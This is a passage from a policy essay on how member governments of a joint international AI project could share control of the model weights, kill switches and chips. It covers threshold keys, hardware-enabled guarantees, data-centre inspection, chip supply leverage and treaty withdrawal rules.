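### Splitting a key

Threshold keys go back to *How to Share a Secret* (1979) by the cryptographer Adi Shamir. He begins with a puzzle about 11 scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method needs only one number per person.

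Suppose three governments want any two of them to be able to recover a secret number, 7. They use a line that starts at 7 and has a random slope, say 3, so its formula is 7 + 3*x*. They work modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. At *x* = 1, 2 and 3, the line gives 10, 13 and 16, which become 10, 2 and 5. Each government gets one of these numbers as its share.

Two points determine a line, so the governments holding 10 and 2 can work out the secret together. Their line changes by −8 at each step, which is the same as 3 modulo 11, and going back one step from 10 gives the secret, 7. A government with only one share learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret from 0 to 10 matches exactly one line through its point. Real keys are much longer numbers, and a key that needs six holders uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

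The members can also replace all the shares without changing the secret, by choosing a new curve with the same starting point. If a country leaves, its old share won't combine with the new ones, so it becomes useless once the others destroy their old shares. Whoever creates the key could secretly keep a copy of it. The members can avoid this by generating the key jointly, so that nobody ever has the whole number.

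The number of key holders required to act can be set too high. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to cancel an election result because one of its three trustees had lost his part of the key and the system needed all three, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association then lowered the requirement to two of three, as Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reports. If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a share, the old rule fails about 6% of the time and the new one about 0.1%. However, two trustees could now read the votes without the third.

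For an AI project, the main limitation of a threshold key is that it protects the weights only while they are stored in an encrypted file. To run the model, engineers have to decrypt the weights and load them into the chips. A government that changes its mind a week later can refuse to unlock the file again, but that doesn't stop a model that is already running or affect a decrypted copy. The country that hosted the training could most easily have kept such a copy, because the weights first existed on its machines.

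Researchers have proposed ways to extend shared control to a running model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes dividing the weights among the parties so that using the model requires everyone's cooperation. It found relatively little work on this approach. The model could also be slow, because requests might have to pass through computers in several countries. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) instead proposes "secure weight modules", hardware that would keep the weights in protected custody. These could support international commitments about who may use a model, but according to the paper, secure custody isn't a complete solution.

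### A key that doesn't match the votes

Under MacAskill's proposal, any six of the nine founders could unlock the weights. A vote to release them also requires six founders, but it requires two thirds of the votes as well, which gives the United States a veto. Unlocking the weights does not require two thirds of the votes, so if the United States vetoed a release, six of the other eight founders could still unlock them and run the model in data centres on their own territory.

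US officials would probably notice this before signing. Shamir's method can easily fix it by giving some members more shares than others. In his example, a company president has three shares, a vice-president two and an ordinary executive one. If the United States held four of 12 shares, eight allies held one each, and unlocking took nine, the United States and any five allies could open the file. The eight allies could not open it alone, because they would be one share short.

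But this gives the allies little protection against the danger the key is meant to address. If the United States seized the data centres and kept a decrypted copy, its allies would be left with an encrypted file they could never open. The original six-of-nine key is much better for them in that case, since they could keep using the same model. A compromise is to create 11 shares, require eight, and give the United States three.

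| Key rule | United States and any five allies | Allies without the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Nine shares, six needed, one each | Can unlock | Any six can unlock |
| 12 shares, nine needed, United States holds four | Can unlock | Cannot unlock |
| 11 shares, eight needed, United States holds three | Can unlock | All eight must agree |

With 11 shares, the American veto would hold unless every ally opposed it. Unanimous opposition is unlikely in an ordinary dispute but fairly likely after a seizure. The treaty would have to recognise this exception to the veto, or the key and the voting rule would still conflict.

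### Who may pull the switch

The kill switches are harder to judge because MacAskill says only that the leaders of all the founding members would "have access to" them. This could mean that each leader can shut down every data centre, that each can shut down only those in their own country, or that several must act together.

If each founder can stop the whole project alone, and each has a 2% chance a year of doing so by mistake or under coercion, the project has a 17% chance of at least one such stop every year. Over five years, the chance is 60%. Requiring more founders makes accidents much rarer, but it also makes the switch less useful against the United States. Suppose that during an American seizure each of the eight allies has only a 30% chance of daring to act, because it fears retaliation. If they all decide independently, the results are:

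| Founders needed for a stop | Mistaken or coerced stop in a given year | Stop during an American seizure |
|---|---|---|
| One | 17% | 94% |
| Two | 1.3% | 74% |
| Three | 0.06% | 45% |
| Six | Almost 0% | 1% |

The switch would be almost useless if it required six founders, as major votes do. Two founders seems a sensible minimum on these numbers, though if a single American threat frightened all eight allies, even a switch that needed only one of them might go unused. The members could also limit the harm from mistakes by letting one founder stop the machines for two days and requiring three to extend the stop.

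A switch in Virginia also has to work while Americans control the building, and given enough time they could probably disconnect it. Bostrom's scheme, in which data centres run only while they receive signed messages from enough governments, is stronger because blocking the messages would stop the machines. The United States could still try to replace the equipment that checks the messages. The switches would be most dependable in the allies' own countries, where a government could have the electricity cut off.

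### Chips that need permission

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the control inside the hardware. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could see all the data and instructions going in and out of the chip. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the system would erase its secret keys and perhaps disable the chip permanently. Governments could set the second processor to block a large training run until several of them had signed a permission.

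Controls on the chips would let a junior party withhold consent to training, and could also let it halt the chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chips might need a signed update every three months to keep working, so partners could stop them by refusing to sign. That could take up to three months, which is far too slow for an emergency. Shorter intervals would help, but they would also make it easier for a missed signature to shut down a hospital's AI.

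If every government had to sign each renewal, any one of them could demand a favour by threatening to shut down all the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore separates changing the rules from extending them. A new rule would need every major government's signature, while a majority could extend the existing rules if negotiations failed. Smaller states could vote as a bloc and share one signature. In a project with nine founders, the United States and four allies would form a majority and could keep the old rules in force, so the allies should be careful about what the first rules permit.

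A government might also agree publicly to a stricter rule while secretly signing an extension of the old one for its own data centres. Requiring more signatures would make this harder, and chips could report which rules they were using, but the government could still claim that some of its chips had gone missing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that it is easy to prove something was signed, but that proving it wasn't would probably require evidence from every device that holds the signing key.

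The most dangerous case is a state that finds a way around the controls and then refuses to sign the fix, because it could race ahead while everyone else's chips were still restricted. Partly for this reason, *International Security Applications* predicts that agreements will be more stable if the chips only report their activity and governments handle punishment. Each side could then abandon the limits as soon as it caught the other cheating. This is a good argument for an agreement between two blocs of similar strength, but it is much less persuasive for the Netherlands, whose threat to start its own race would not deter the United States.

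None of this hardware is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 methods on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative. The last column below shows what a host could still do if it decided to break the agreement.

| Method | Ansari's rating | What the host could still do |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Deployable now | Expel the inspectors |
| Export controls on chips | Deployable now | Keep using the chips it has |
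| Remote checks of a chip's location | Near-term, using software | Use the chip for forbidden work without moving it |
| Off-switches built into chips | Needs research and development | Use older chips |
| Training that needs several parties' signatures | Speculative, with no prototype | Train on chips outside the scheme |

Some of the technology needed for enforcement exists. Nvidia's H100 can already prove that it is running approved firmware, though Ansari considers this better suited to limited checks on single chips than to a full training run. Nobody has settled what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond. Ansari also finds that proposals for several countries to share the power to disable chips still lack a detailed design.

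*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips that run only approved jobs are two to five years away, with widespread use taking longer. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls and another four years to deploy them. If the companies started at the end of 2026, they would finish between 2032 and 2034. Governments that want this option therefore have to pay for the research well before they agree on a treaty. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) makes the same point about lead times.

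### Watching the data centres

Inspection can start much sooner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements and divides the work into keeping known data centres within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. In known data centres, inspectors would have continuing access to the chips, supported by cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work. If the inspectors couldn't verify what some chips were doing, the operators would switch those chips off or, as a last resort, close the whole site.

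Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be sufficient, but they assess only technical feasibility and set aside sovereignty, which is the main difficulty here. Inspectors in Virginia can discover that Americans have started an unapproved run, but they can't stop the guards from removing them. They can warn the allies, as could the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside the companies, and a warning is very useful if the allies still have chips to withhold.

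Automated monitoring is less certain. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But the result comes from data centres that weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who were.

A senior party could also cheat at an undeclared site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's search of public sources, which located facilities containing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch focused on large sites, and it could link 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Even so, many chips remain unaccounted for, and a secret project could use them. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

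How well inspectors can enforce a limit on training compute depends on how high the members set it. Running at 40% of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to perform 10^27 operations, the threshold in MacAskill's draft treaty, but only three days to reach MAGIC's initial cap of 10^24. Inspectors could enforce the higher limit fairly well today, unless a cheat linked many hidden sites, but would struggle to enforce the lower one. Better training methods will make dangerous models possible with fewer operations, so members will eventually want a lower limit that they can't easily check.

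Spreading the data centres among members is a simpler protection, because each host has physical control over part of the project. If half the chips were in allied countries, the United States could seize only the other half. The draft treaty requires this division but would let a single ally host the whole foreign half. The allies should spread that half across several countries, since Washington could pressure one host much more easily than four.

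Unfortunately, tight security favours keeping the machines in one place. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a draft for the highest of five security levels, which is meant to resist the most capable states. It would confine each set of machines with access to the weights to one building, with no direct network connection to similar machines elsewhere. Large transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft leaves open how these rules would affect training across several sites. Members could still run finished models in several countries, but the largest training run might have to take place in one, and its host would have the first copy of the weights.

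### Supply, law and the price of leaving

Allies can refuse to supply more chips even if they can't shut down the machines already running. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has six to 59 manufacturers. He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. Registered serial numbers and random audits would help track the chips.

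Cutting off the supply of new chips would take effect slowly against a country that already has most of the world's chips. If the American stock would normally double every year, a complete cut-off would take nothing away on the first day, but the United States would have half the chips it had expected after one year and an eighth after three. The threat could deter a government that expects a long competition, but probably not one that thinks it is six months from superintelligence.

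Legal action could work faster if the American company complied. Congress could put the allies' consent rights into a statute and let them sue in American courts, which could order the company to stop. The company's lawyers would take such an order far more seriously than a complaint from a treaty committee. But Congress could repeal the statute, and a later American law also overrides an earlier treaty in American courts. Britain learned from the McMahon Act that an agreement with a president may count for little once Congress legislates. Repeal would at least be public, giving the allies some time to respond.

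Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act allows the president to control the distribution of materials, services and facilities needed for national defence. Read literally, the Act might let the government monopolise enough compute to stop frontier training outside its own project, though it is contested whether it could do so without Congress or the courts. The government might use the same power to take over the American half of a joint project. The allies should therefore insist on an American statute that exempts the project's machines from such orders.

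The treaty also needs rules on leaving, which MacAskill's draft lacks. A departing member might have to give six months' notice, accept inspections during that time, and give up its investment. If the United States left, the notice would matter more than the lost investment, because it would give the allies time to issue new key shares and secure their own data centres. But Washington might ignore the notice period if it thought six months was long enough to lose the AI race.

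A financial penalty would work only if the allies could collect it without American help. They could keep the American deposit in a bank outside the United States, or hold back chipmaking machines the United States had already paid for. Chips in an allied data centre would serve the same purpose, as long as they didn't need an American signature to run. A promise to pay compensation after leaving would be worth much less, because the allies couldn't make Washington pay.
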